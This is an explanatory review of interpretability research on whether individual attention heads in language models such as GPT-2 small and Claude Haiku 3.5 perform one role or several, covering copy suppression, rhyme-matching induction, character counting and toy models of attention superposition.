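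Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's useful effect, and 28.7% fitted none of the categories. Replacing the head's output with its output on other random text, instead of the average, gave shares of 33% for succession, 11% for acronyms, 11% for copying an earlier token and 10% for predicting an item beyond the next one in the sequence. In a separate test on 64 numbered lists and citations, head 12.0 contributed more to the correct answer than any other head in every case.

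The succession role has more support than the acronym role. Succession shows up in the weights, in ordinary text and in the numbered lists, while the evidence for acronyms comes only from ordinary text, and a rule that checks a single letter will sometimes match by chance. Still, the cases where the head helped most include ones like "Medical Research Council Technology (", where the model has to continue with "MR", and it's hard to see how incrementing anything would produce that.

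It is less obvious whether succession is itself one job or several. Gould and colleagues found that the sequences partly share one representation, so separate features for days, months and digits need not mean three separate jobs. The model's vectors for "2", "32", "February" and "second" all contain a direction that roughly means "the position ends in 2", and the head reads such directions to find the next item. A simple classifier trained only on numerals to recover the last digit of the position was right on 94 of 102 items from other sequences, including Roman numerals. One mechanism therefore seems to handle both numbers and months, but it may not handle days and letters, because adding or removing these directions did not change the head's predictions for them.

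Skipping ahead in a sequence is probably not a separate job either. The head's OV circuit favours later items over earlier ones in general, so "first" makes both "second" and "third" more likely.

### Copy suppression, the best case for a single role

The most thorough study of a single head also concerns GPT-2 small, but it supports the opposite view. McDougall and colleagues argue that head 10.7 has one main role, which they call copy suppression, on all the text the model processes. For the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier components wrongly predict that "love" will come next, because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 responds by attending back to "love" and lowering its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

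Both halves of this mechanism are visible in the weights. The OV weights determine how the head changes the logits when it attends to a token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten that the head suppresses most. The QK weights determine which tokens the head attends to. When the query is the direction that stands for predicting a given token, the head attends most strongly to that same token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. A head that matched similar vectors could also produce this QK result, since GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to predict them. But the match is much weaker when the query is the token's own encoding, so head 10.7 seems to attend to tokens that the model is about to predict rather than to repeats of the current one.

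To find out how much of the head's behaviour this covers, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does. They kept its output only from earlier tokens that the model was already predicting strongly (the top 5%), and of that output only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They then compared the model's predictions with the original ones, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

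effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

On OpenWebText this came to 76.9%. Where the head mattered most, in the top 1% of cases, it was 88.1%.

The 76.9% covers only the head's direct effect on the output, although the researchers found that most of its effect on the loss is direct. The test also started with the head's actual attention and filtered it, so the result doesn't show that they can predict when the head will act or how strongly. A stricter version, which also restricted the queries to predicted tokens, recovered less. Close to a quarter of the effect remains unexplained, so the head may also do smaller jobs.

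Even so, no other head discussed so far has a short description that works as well on unselected text as 10.7's. That description also covers two types of head that earlier researchers had labelled using narrow tasks, those that suppress the correct name in a sentence and those that suppress the continuation of a repeated sequence. Head 10.7 scores highest in GPT-2 small on both behaviours.

Head 10.7 is the strongest example of a head with one role, but it shares that role, suppressing copying, with head 11.10 in the next layer. When 10.7 has already lowered a token's logit, there is less for 11.10 to suppress. When researchers ablate 10.7, 11.10 often makes up for part of the lost suppression.

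### How far to trust the 90% figure

Kissane and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound. Several unrelated features are evidence that a head has more than one role, but ten related features are only weak evidence that it has a single role, since others may appear further down the list. They examined only ten features per head, whereas an even split of a layer's 24,576 features among its twelve heads would give each about 2,000. By this argument, some of the 14 candidates probably have other roles, which would put the true figure above 90%.

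That argument assumes that the features which looked unrelated really were, and there are a few reasons to doubt it.

Some features may be artefacts of the SAE, and about one in five had no clear interpretation. Suppose that every head had exactly one role, and that each of its top ten features had an independent 20% chance of looking unrelated for this reason alone. Then only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of heads would have ten related features, which is close to the 9.7% in the survey. But another 57% of heads would have just one or two seemingly unrelated features, and the survey found only 5.6%. Noise of this kind could therefore explain the share of heads with ten related features, but most of the 118 mixed heads need some other explanation.

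SAEs also divide one behaviour into many features, and a larger SAE divides it more finely, an effect known as feature splitting. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found 586 features for which at least 60% of the weight came from one induction head. Most represented the prediction of a particular next word, such as "board", by induction. Of the 586, 450 passed a test of whether they fired where induction predicted, compared with 3 of 500 control features. These features are easy to recognise as one job because induction is already familiar. If a head did something equally uniform that nobody had yet named, ten features that each captured a narrow part of it could easily look unrelated.

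The judgement of what counts as "unrelated" is the weakest part of the estimate. All ten top features of head 5.10 track the topic of a passage and make words related to it more likely. The annotator classed the head as having several roles because some of the topics were unrelated, though Kissane and colleagues accept that "context head" could reasonably describe a single role. But the annotator classed head 9.0 as a single-role candidate, even though its features concern what is happening to time, where focus should be and what someone does to their eyes. It isn't clear why these assorted concepts count as one job if the topics tracked by head 5.10 count as several. A second annotator might have classed many heads differently.

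The survey also counts features without weighting them by their effect. One job could account for nine-tenths of a head's effect, and the head could still fail the survey's test because of a few features that are almost never active. McDougall and colleagues measured the share of a head's effect that one description covers, which seems closer to what we want to know, but doing this for one head took an entire research project.

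Most heads in GPT-2 small probably do more than one thing, at the level people usually describe them, such as "copies digits" or "continues web links". The proportion could be well below 90% if broader descriptions are allowed. The survey is also weak evidence of how often several heads share one job, because ranking features by a head's share favours those that the head writes nearly alone. Some SAE features are shared. One in the two-layer model is active inside questions that begin with "Which", and three heads in the same layer each account for more than a tenth of the variation in its activity.

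### Surveys of larger and newer models

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, studied six models up to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Without running the models on text, they used each head's OV weights to compute how strongly attending to any one token would promote any other. They then checked 20 relations, such as country to capital, verb to past tense and English to French, and counted a head as implementing a relation if it strongly promoted the right token for at least 15% of the pairs. In one test, removing the heads they had identified as implementing the country-to-capital relation cut accuracy on such questions from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%.

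They also had GPT-4o describe the strongest mappings of each head in two of the models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, and obtained descriptions for 62% of heads. The method leaves out the QK circuit, so it can't distinguish a head that copies the previous token from one that copies by induction. It will therefore miss some cases where a head has multiple roles, including the two that head 1.4 has in docstrings.

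Sources disagree on whether the problem gets worse as models get larger. Elhelo and Geva found that smaller models tend to put more relations on a single head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, says that larger models have more functions per head. Both could be right, because Elhelo and Geva used a fixed list of 20 relations, which a larger model can spread over more heads, and those heads may also have functions that aren't on the list. For now, Elhelo and Geva's result deserves more weight because it was measured, but only for the kinds of relations they tested.

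More recent studies usually start with a set of functions and look for the heads that serve them. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) scored the heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on eight functions, including retrieval, logical reasoning and calculation, and fewer than 7% of heads had an importance score above 0.001. The other heads could still have several jobs each outside those eight functions. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) examined translation in EuroLLM and Gemma 3 models and found single heads that serve several language pairs, some of which also serve different grammatical phenomena. It calls them "general-purpose" heads and suggests that what they write to the residual stream has a common component that helps with several tasks. If so, some of these heads have one job that is useful for several tasks,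 and counting tasks would overstate how many jobs they have.

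## Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 examined over all kinds of text

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues studied four heads closely, rather than surveying many, using a broad sample of text. The heads are in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. To study them, the researchers built HeadVis, a tool that ranks a model's heads by simple scores and displays the passages where a given head attends most strongly. It can also use the expansion given earlier to break any attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The features come from a list of 10 million learned by a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but describes several layers at once.

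The four heads are not a random sample. Two came from earlier studies of particular tasks, and the researchers chose one of those two because its behaviours separated cleanly. So the four heads show what kinds of head exist in a large model, but not how common each kind is.

### An induction head that matches rhymes

HeadVis finds induction heads by scoring how much each head attends, on ordinary text, to the token it would attend to if it copied literally. Induction heads in the early layers mostly do copy literally. Many in the middle layers match more loosely, and the score misses these looser matches because it counts only identical tokens.

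In a poem, one of these looser heads attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before. In the strongest feature pair behind this, the query feature is an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature is a newline after an "ee" sound. The head's OV circuit then turns "the current token is a newline" into "say newline", as in literal induction. The looseness is entirely in the QK circuit, which still matches X with prev(X), but X is now a sound rather than a token.

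The same head also does ordinary induction, for example by attending from the end of "I'm" to the token that followed an earlier "I'm". One short rule covers both cases, although a list of the head's matches would look varied. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

Loose and literal matching can also be done by different heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes concept induction heads, which handle tasks such as translating words, and token induction heads, which copy text verbatim. When the researchers ablated the token heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied. This is stronger evidence than we have for the rhyming head, whose detailed explanation comes from attributions within one poem.

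### Line widths, years and split words

The second head first attracted attention in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which explains how Claude Haiku 3.5 determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. On such text, this early-layer head attends from one newline to the previous one and computes the width of the line between them, with help from character-counting heads in the layer before.

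On a broad sample of text the head does two other things. The model's tokeniser splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776" for 1776, and the head attends from the second to the first. It also attends from the later part of a split word to the earlier part, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". All but a few of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at fitted at least one of the three behaviours. Head 1.4 in the docstring model was much messier.

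The three behaviours could be one if tokens that look different to a person produce similar vectors inside the head. To check, the researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs at the pairs of tokens where its output was largest. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets. The researchers had labelled the points by fixed rules about tokens, without using the PCA, so the match between labels and clusters is evidence that the behaviours differ inside the head.

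PCA can still mislead, because two behaviours might differ along high-variance directions that hardly affect the attention score, or differ only along directions that PCA leaves out. Luger and colleagues therefore treat PCA as a way to generate hypotheses, though they are "fairly confident" that this head is polysemantic.

The feature weights are evidence against explaining two of the head's behaviours by a single mechanism that joins the pieces of anything the tokeniser has split. The researchers found that the features that interact most strongly with a feature for years in this head all concerned years. A general joining mechanism should also have involved pieces of words.

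Even the explanation of the years behaviour is incomplete. The feature pairs match "the current token is 1" with a feature for the three digits that follow, which suggests that the head should handle every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The tokeniser splits 1987 in the same way as 1986, so the split can't be the reason, and Luger and colleagues offer no other. They tested this with only one prompt, so the cut-off might differ in other text. Explaining individual examples did not produce a rule that predicts the head's behaviour.

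Examining heads on text outside the original task can reveal how to disrupt that task. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some heads that normally attend from a newline to the previous newline attend instead to "@@" in git diffs (listings of changes to code), where it is a delimiter and a reasonable place to start counting. When they inserted "@@" into ordinary wrapped prose, the heads attended partly to it and the model stopped reliably predicting the line break. They also tried inserting 180 different two-character strings. A newline remained the most likely next token after most of them, and the few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code delimiters such as ">>" and "}}". Attending to "@@" is probably part of the same job as attending to newlines, since in both kinds of text the head finds where the current line starts.

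### A general role behind answer selection

Kamath and colleagues found the third head while studying multiple-choice questions. Suppose a prompt asks when the Second World War ended and option B is 1945. A feature meaning "correct answer" is active at the tokens of option B, and at the end of the prompt another feature signals that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. These features interact in the QK circuits of a few heads, which attend to option B and copy its letter. When the researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature at B and added it to a wrong option, the model's answer changed.

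None of the passages that activate this head most strongly are multiple-choice questions, which are rare in ordinary text. The head is also active when the model fills in a sentiment label or continues a dialogue between two speakers. Each case involves different features, and the query feature for multiple choice is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. In the GPT-2 small survey, this head could easily have counted as having several roles.

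PCA was inconclusive because the head's queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, so Luger and colleagues examined the geometry of the features. They passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up close to it. These features are nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream, but the key weights map them close together. The nearest ones all mean something like "this is the relevant content", and they are active in many contexts besides multiple choice. The same happens on the query side.

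The attention score explains why this matters. A key-side feature with direction d_b contributes to the score only through its projection:

contribution = f_b · q · (d_b W_K)

Here q is the query vector and f_b is how strongly the feature is active. If two features have the same projection, every query scores them identically, so the head cannot respond to one while ignoring the other, even if a person would assign them to different tasks. This is a better reason to group them than an annotator's sense that they seem related, and the survey of GPT-2 small lacked it.

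The OV circuit supports the same interpretation, because it copied content stored at the attended token in every example the researchers examined. They suggest that the head helps the model repeat earlier material by identifying what the model is about to mention, and that answering multiple-choice questions is one case of this.

Their best guess is that the head has a single role, but they say they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and they have no description precise enough to test by searching the dataset for passages that don't fit. "Relevant content" is so flexible that it's hard to say what wouldn't fit. The geometry suggests a test that doesn't depend on the wording. If the head treats these features alike, adding the sentiment feature to a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question should make the head attend to that answer, much as adding the "correct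 answer" feature does.

### A head that avoids places that belong together

The fourth head, in the middle layers, attends mostly between places, people and teams, but its attention patterns are puzzling. In one passage it attends to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. In another it attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

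The Kidd example suggested that the head might avoid items that belong together. Luger and colleagues tried sentences with one item out of place and found that the head attends from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, although Modrić was the one who played for Real Madrid. They then generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and claim that all are in a certain country, when one is foreign. In 98% of cases, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

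To see how the head does this, the researchers computed its query vector for each country and its key vector for each city, using simple sentences about one country or city at a time. They subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key, which removes what all countries or all cities have in common. They then measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

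| Vectors compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other countries' cities' keys | +0.01 |

So the head's weights turn a mild resemblance between a country and its cities into a strong opposition, while foreign cities score about average. The foreign city stands out because the softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so lowering the other cities' scores raises its share. If belonging to the country lowers a city's score by k and all else is equal, the foreign city gets e^k times as much attention as each of the others. This mechanism is called "same-set suppression" because it lowers the scores of the country's own cities. A researcher who examined only the link from the country to the foreign city could miss it.

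On ordinary text, however, some of the head's strongest examples have nothing to do with places, and others show attention between places in the same region with no odd one out. The researchers think they have found part of what the head does with places. The 98% measures how well the rule works on sentences designed for it, and there is no comparable figure for the rest of the head's behaviour.

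The link from "Ivory" to "a" fits the pattern, although it first looked like an exception. The passage is about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast is the only other country it mentions. In the feature pair that contributes most to the attention score, the query feature stands for Ivory Coast, while the key feature, which is active at the token "a", is a Zambian one. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it fell to 0.10.

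These drops fit the suppression of places that belong together, but the researchers also tried the other 51 African countries. The median for those was 0.27, well above the figure for Zambia but much further below the figure for Ivory Coast. Being a different country from Zambia therefore explains only part of the original attention, and the rest must come from something more specific to Ivory Coast or to the wording.

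The word "a" has no connection with Zambia, so the researchers looked for the source of the Zambian feature. The only related token earlier in the passage is "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. They ranked all the model's heads by how much each attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found an earlier head whose OV circuit writes exactly the Zambian features that the later head reads at "a".

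The later head's attention pattern makes sense only if we know what the earlier head wrote, not just what the tokens are. This is K-composition, and as in the induction circuit, it does not require a unit that spans layers, because one head still moves information about Zambia and the other still compares places.

### Several functions without superposition

Luger and colleagues argue that a head with several jobs, such as the line-width head, need not share them with other heads, because a head, unlike a neuron, can write in many directions. If a neuron is active for both French text and basketball, later layers need other neurons to tell which it was. The meaning is then spread over several neurons, which is called superposition. A head can write the results of each job in a separate subspace, so a later component can read one without the other.

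This works only if the head also keeps the jobs separate when it reads. W_OV acts on everything in the residual stream at an attended token, so if the stream at "interpret" contained something that the years job normally copies, the head would write that too. The jobs also share one attention pattern, so the head would have to divide its attention at any position that needed two of them at once. The line-width head seems to avoid this second problem easily, since a token is seldom both a newline and the end of a year.

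One would expect separate clusters in the head's outputs if it used separate subspaces, but the clusters do not show that the head works alone, because other heads might do part of each job. Luger and colleagues say they have not determined whether their line-width head is in superposition.

They propose a more direct test of its polysemanticity, which is to replace it with three heads that each perform one behaviour and together reproduce the original:

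A X W_OV ≈ A¹ X W_OV¹ + A² X W_OV² + A³ X W_OV³

The three heads must have different attention patterns as well as reproduce the original output, so that the years head is active only on years. If all three used the original attention pattern and divided W_OV among them, their sum would be exact, but each head would still be doing part of every job. Each head would also need a harmless default target for all other positions, such as the marker at the start of the text. The years head would also have to reproduce the unexplained cut-off at 1986, so the test would check more than the three labels.

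A successful split would show that the behaviours are separable, but not whether other heads contribute to them. Luger and colleagues would like to see one head split before anyone tries to automate the procedure for all heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) takes a related approach, breaking the query and key weights into smaller components and expressing each attention score as a sum of interactions between pairs of these components.

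Haiku's weights are not public, but models with public weights may have similar heads. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, now offers HeadVis for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

### Why one role may still be hard to describe

Splitting a head solves only part of the problem, because some pieces may be hard to understand even when each has a single role. The difficulty comes from rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions a matrix uses.

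The simplest possible QK circuit has rank one. Its score is a product of two numbers:

score(i, j) = (x_i · u)(x_j · v)

If we know what the directions u and v represent, we can describe the circuit as "attend from u to v". Transcoder features for MLPs are equally simple, since each reads from one direction and writes to one. A full-size head sums dozens of such products, and nothing in the model singles out one way of splitting the sum as correct.

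A high-rank head can still have a role that is easy to describe. Literal induction needs many directions because it has to match thousands of different tokens, each with a copy of itself, yet "find the earlier copy" describes the whole operation. Same-set suppression is similar, because one rule covers many countries. In both cases, a simple relation between the query side and the key side replaces a long list of pairs. High rank becomes a problem when nobody can state such a relation.

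The answer-selection head may be such a case. If its key weights mapped every kind of relevant content to the same vector, the QK circuit would be simple, but the head could not choose between two pieces of relevant content in one passage. The examples suggest that it does choose, by matching what the model is about to produce with content marked in a corresponding way. So it probably keeps some of the differences between contexts, and a full description would have to capture them. Its OV circuit also needs many directions because it copies many kinds of content.

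Nobody knows how high the rank of a typical role is. Luger and colleagues think most roles might fit in two to six dimensions, a range in which earlier work has interpreted features, but that some might need nearly all of a head's dimensions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* gives some grounds for optimism. Its method estimates a feature's rank in the space where queries and keys interact, and it found interpretable low-rank features in the open models Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. The same heads could still have other roles of much higher rank, since part of the attention score can remain unexplained.

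Current methods for decomposing attention may hide high-rank roles by splitting them up. SAEs trained on attention outputs, and two newer alternatives that Luger and colleagues discuss, describe a layer's output with features that each write in one direction. A role that writes in many directions, such as copying by induction or finding the next item in a sequence, therefore becomes many separate features, as happened with the induction head in the two-layer model.

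### How several heads count characters

In the line-breaking study, the heads can be interpreted individually, but none of them performs the whole task. Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from prose and inserted new ones so that no line exceeded a chosen width between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, Claude Haiku 3.5 predicts the breaks in the right places with high probability. To do so, it has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input consists of tokens of varying length.

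In principle one head could count. Suppose it attends by default to the last newline, where it writes nothing, and gives each later token a fixed small weight α. Suppose also that its OV circuit writes, for each token, a fixed vector u multiplied by the token's length ℓ. After j tokens the output is

(1 − αj) · 0 + α(ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_j) u = αc u

where c is the number of characters since the newline. The count is simply the length of a vector that always points the same way. This works for lines of up to 1/α tokens, after which there is no more attention to give.

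A count stored as a vector's length would be hard to use. The vectors for 41 and 42 characters must be far enough apart for the model to distinguish them, so with 150 counts along one line, the longest vector would be enormous. The model also normalises the stream before each read, which removes most differences in length. Claude Haiku 3.5 instead arranges the counts along a twisting curve, so their vectors point in different directions. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in the average vectors for the 150 counts. When the researchers removed those dimensions from an early layer, predictions got much worse only where the next token was a newline.

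A head whose inputs lie along nearly straight lines can't produce such a curve alone, because its output is a weighted average of linearly transformed inputs. Several heads can produce one together, because their outputs are added. For example, one head's output might grow along a direction u for the first 20 characters and then stay constant, while a second head's output starts to grow only after that, along a different direction v. The sum moves along u and then turns towards v.

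The real heads work roughly like this. In the first layer, each important counting head attends only to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The heads switch over at different points. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* follows one of them, called L0H1, in detail:

- For about the first four tokens, it attends to the newline and writes in favour of counts between 5 and 20, and against counts between 30 and 80.
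- Once it no longer attends to the newline at all, the line must contain about eight tokens. At some five characters each, that makes 40, which is the head's default estimate.
- If the tokens it attends to are short, it shifts the estimate down, and if they are long, it shifts it up.
- In between, it mixes these outputs in proportion to its attention.

L0H1 is therefore a crude estimator that is most useful for short lines. The model improves its estimate by adding the outputs of other heads with different switching points. The summed output of five first-layer heads predicts the true count with an R² of 0.93, meaning it accounts for 93% of the variation. Adding second-layer heads, for 11 heads in all, raises the R² to 0.97. The second-layer heads also measure token lengths, but they can refine the first layer's estimate.

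These figures show how much information the heads' outputs contain, but not how much the model would lose without any one head, since the ablation removed a subspace rather than a head. MLPs contribute too, though the attention heads affect the count about four times as much.

The model divides the work in a similar way when it compares the count with the line width to compute how much room is left. A "boundary head" attends to the previous newline when the current count is slightly below the width. Its QK circuit rotates the curve for counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The cosine similarity between count and width vectors is at most about 0.25 in the residual stream, but it reaches almost 1 for matching vectors after the head applies its query and key weights.

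Gurnee and colleagues describe three such heads in one layer, each with a different offset. The first produces nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, so it couldn't support the decision alone. The outputs of the other two change most over different ranges, and the sum of all three traces a curve on which the distances are evenly spaced. The researchers say that after finding one boundary head, they correctly predicted that there had to be others, because one head could not produce the curvature. They therefore learned something from describing the group that they could not get from describing the first head.

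A researcher can treat the first-layer counting heads as one unit without looking beyond that layer, but the refined count requires looking at two layers because the later heads build on the earlier estimate. In both cases, one can still see what each head does even though the work is spread across several, so Luger and colleagues don't count the line-breaking heads as attention superposition. They know of no confirmed example of it in a real language model. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when one views several together.

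## Small models that split one computation between heads

Researchers look for attention superposition under controlled conditions by training small models on rules they choose themselves. They can then compare the number of rules a model has to learn with its number of heads. Most of these models have a single attention layer, so heads cannot compose and each head affects the output only directly.

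### Rules that link three tokens

Many of the experiments use skip-trigrams. The skip-trigram A … B → X makes X more likely as the next token when the current token is B and A has appeared earlier. Elhage and colleagues use the term to describe what one-layer attention-only models learn. One of their examples is Israel … K → nes, which begins to spell Knesset, Israel's parliament.

The rule involves three tokens, but no part of the head compares all three. The QK circuit determines how strongly B attends to A, and the OV circuit determines how much A raises the logit for X, so the effect has roughly the form of a product:

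f(A, B, X) = f₁(A, B) · f₂(A, X)

Suppose the model also needs A … C → Y. This creates the same problem as "keep in bay", described earlier. Whether the head attends to A from B or from C, it adds a vector in the same direction, that of x_A W_OV, and only the length differs. It can therefore favour X at both positions or Y at both, but not X at B and Y at C.

Researchers call rules OV-incoherent when they share a source token but the right output depends on which token is attending to it.

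### Three rules in two heads

Two heads can sometimes implement more than two rules between them, as this example with made-up numbers illustrates. Suppose that after A, the token B should lead to X, C to Y and D to Z. When attending to A, head 1 adds 2, −2 and 1 to the logits for X, Y and Z, and head 2 adds −2, 2 and 1. A head that isn't needed attends to the marker at the start of the text and adds nothing.

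| Current token | Heads attending to A | Logits for X, Y, Z | Top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 2, −2, 1 | X |
| C | 2 | −2, 2, 1 | Y |
| D | 1 and 2 | 0, 0, 2 | Z |

At D, the two heads cancel on X and Y and reinforce each other on Z. Neither head ranks Z first on its own, so a researcher who read their OV circuits separately would label them the X head and the Y head and find no sign of the third rule. Ablating head 2 would also be confusing, because the logits at D for X, Y and Z would become 2, −2 and 1, and the model would predict X, which the rules assign to a different token.

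If each of H heads either attends to A or doesn't, there are 2^H − 1 combinations in which at least one does, or 15 for four heads. In principle each combination can have its own top prediction. One way to do this is to assign a different answer to every group of heads. Each head that attends to A then adds 1/√n to the score of the answer for every group it belongs to, where n is the size of that group. The answer assigned to the exact group of heads attending to A always scores highest, though its lead shrinks as the number of heads grows.

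### Anthropic's toy models

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* introduced the idea of attention head superposition using small one-layer transformers. Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan trained them on random token sequences in which certain OV-incoherent skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. When there were more of these conflicting rules than heads, the models spread the rules across heads. In the published example, at least two heads share each rule. The researchers concluded that studying one head in isolation can mislead, because a rule may look like something else when only part of it is visible. They also asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments described at a lab meeting.

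At that point they didn't know what algorithm the models had learned. Two months later, after studying a simpler model with two heads, Anthropic reported that two heads are enough for a large number of these rules, with no error at all. In terms of the example above, the heads work like this:

- One head always attends from the current token to itself. It writes X at B, Y at C and Z at D, whether or not A has appeared.
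- The other head attends to A if A is present, and writes nothing. If A is absent, it attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of the other head's output.

The two heads' outputs cancel unless A has appeared, in which case the correct prediction remains. This avoids the conflict because the OV circuit reads different tokens (B, C or D) instead of always reading A. Adding more rules requires no more heads, at least until the heads have too few dimensions to distinguish the tokens.

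This undermines the original interpretation, which counted three skip-trigrams in two heads as more behaviours than heads. All three amount to one conditional: if A has appeared, predict the current token's partner. A transformer also has a direct path from the current token to the output that bypasses attention. If training could shape that path to predict the partner, a single cancelling head would be enough instead of two.

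The models that Anthropic trained divide the work less neatly, with each head taking a subset of the skip-trigrams. Even so, the researchers wrote that they were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description of their example, at least in the strict sense used for features that share directions.

A third model, from Anthropic in January 2024, is closer to that strict sense because it starts from the behaviours themselves. The researchers made up five attentional features, each with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, and trained a model to squeeze them into two heads. Let m_h be the pair of numbers that gives feature h's share in each head. The model used the same shares to mix the patterns and the OV matrices, so the two heads together produce

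Σ_h Σ_g (m_h · m_g) A^h X W_OV^g

The terms with h = g are the features the researchers want. The others are interference, in which one feature's attention pattern moves another feature's content. Interference would vanish if the five vectors m_h were all at right angles to each other, but they lie in a plane, which has room for only two such vectors. In the trained model, the five form a regular geometric pattern much like those in earlier toy models of superposition.

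The researchers found that the OV matrices had to be sparse for this to happen. The formula suggests that when each feature copies only a little of what is in the stream, the wrong pattern usually has nothing to move, so interference causes few errors, whereas with dense matrices every overlap produces errors.

The experiment shows that sharing can help when features are sparse, but the model's task was easier than a real attention layer's. The model received the five attention patterns as input and only had to mix them. A real head has to compute its own pattern with a softmax, which can't produce the negative weights that a linear mixture allows.

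### When the right output depends on another token

Skip-trigrams are also a poor way to count what a one-layer model can do. Softmax divides a fixed amount of attention among tokens, so a head's output can depend on combinations of earlier tokens that no list of skip-trigrams captures.

Suppose a model reads two bits and has to predict "different" or "same". Neither bit alone helps, but two heads can solve this together. If the first bit is 1, head 1 attends to it and writes nothing. If the first bit is 0, head 1 attends to the second bit and predicts "different" for 1 and "same" for 0. Head 2 writes nothing if the first bit is 0, and otherwise attends to the second bit and predicts "same" for 1 and "different" for 0.

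One head isn't enough here. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) cites a recent observation by Viswanathan that no single head followed by a linear classifier can compute this function, known as XOR. The reason is short. The classifier checks whether some weighted sum w of the head's output exceeds a threshold t. Multiplying through by the softmax's denominator, which is always positive, turns this into

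Σ_j e^(s_j) (w · v_j − t) > 0

where s_j is the score and v_j the output for the token at position j. Each term depends on a single token, so the total is g₁(first bit) + g₂(second bit) + a constant. XOR needs this total to be positive for 01 and 10 but not for 00 and 11. But the totals for 01 and 10 add up to the same number as the totals for 00 and 11, so this is impossible. A second head helps because it has its own denominator.

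A later toy model shows this kind of dependence. Its task is called "OV-coherent" because the last token is always 0, so heads never have to serve different destinations. Each input contains two signal tokens, drawn from 1, 2, 3 and 4, among irrelevant ones. At the final 0, the model has to identify the pair, which is one of ten if repeats count and order doesn't. The correct output for a head attending to 3 therefore depends on the other signal token, which the head may not be attending to.

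A model with one layer and two heads learned to do this perfectly. Each head attends almost entirely to one signal token, chosen by a fixed order of preference, and the two orders are reversed. Head 0 prefers 2, then 3, 4 and 1, while head 1 prefers 1, then 4, 3 and 2. Between them they therefore always cover both signal tokens. The order also carries information. If head 0 attends to 3, there can be no 2 in the input, so it doesn't need to support the pair 2–3. In idealised form, the heads support these pairs:

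| Token attended to | Pairs head 0 supports | Pairs head 1 supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1 | 1–1, 1–2, 1–3, 1–4 |
| 2 | 1–2, 2–2, 2–3, 2–4 | 2–2 |
| 3 | 1–3, 3–3, 3–4 | 2–3, 3–3 |
| 4 | 1–4, 4–4 | 2–4, 3–4, 4–4 |

If the input contains 3 and 4, head 0 attends to 3 and head 1 to 4. The only pair on both lists is 3–4, so both heads raise its logit, making it the highest. The same holds for every other pair. The trained heads followed this scheme, though less neatly than the table shows.

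The model's creators presented this as a new kind of superposition. A reader objected that one head could do the whole task more simply. It would attend equally to both signal tokens, and each token would add 3 to the pair made of itself twice and 2 to every other pair that contains it. With 3 and 4 in the input, the pair 3–4 gets 4, the pairs 3–3 and 4–4 get 3 each, and everything else gets 2 or less. With 3 twice, 3–3 gets 6 and the next-highest pairs get 4. The head needs only four dimensions to tell four tokens apart, and the heads in the trained model had five.

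The reader also objected to the word "superposition", which usually means that a model represents more things than it has dimensions or components for, so that no linear transformation can recover them all. Spreading one thing over two heads, perhaps to cancel errors, is a much milder problem that ordinary linear algebra can often undo. Finding ten skip-trigrams in two heads is also weak evidence of superposition if the model isn't actually storing skip-trigrams.

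One of the makers largely agreed, and said they had found the one-head solution on paper before training anything. They pointed out that two heads with one dimension each could also solve the task, and that the simple solution isn't available in that case. But they accepted that sharing and interference between heads are not enough to establish superposition.

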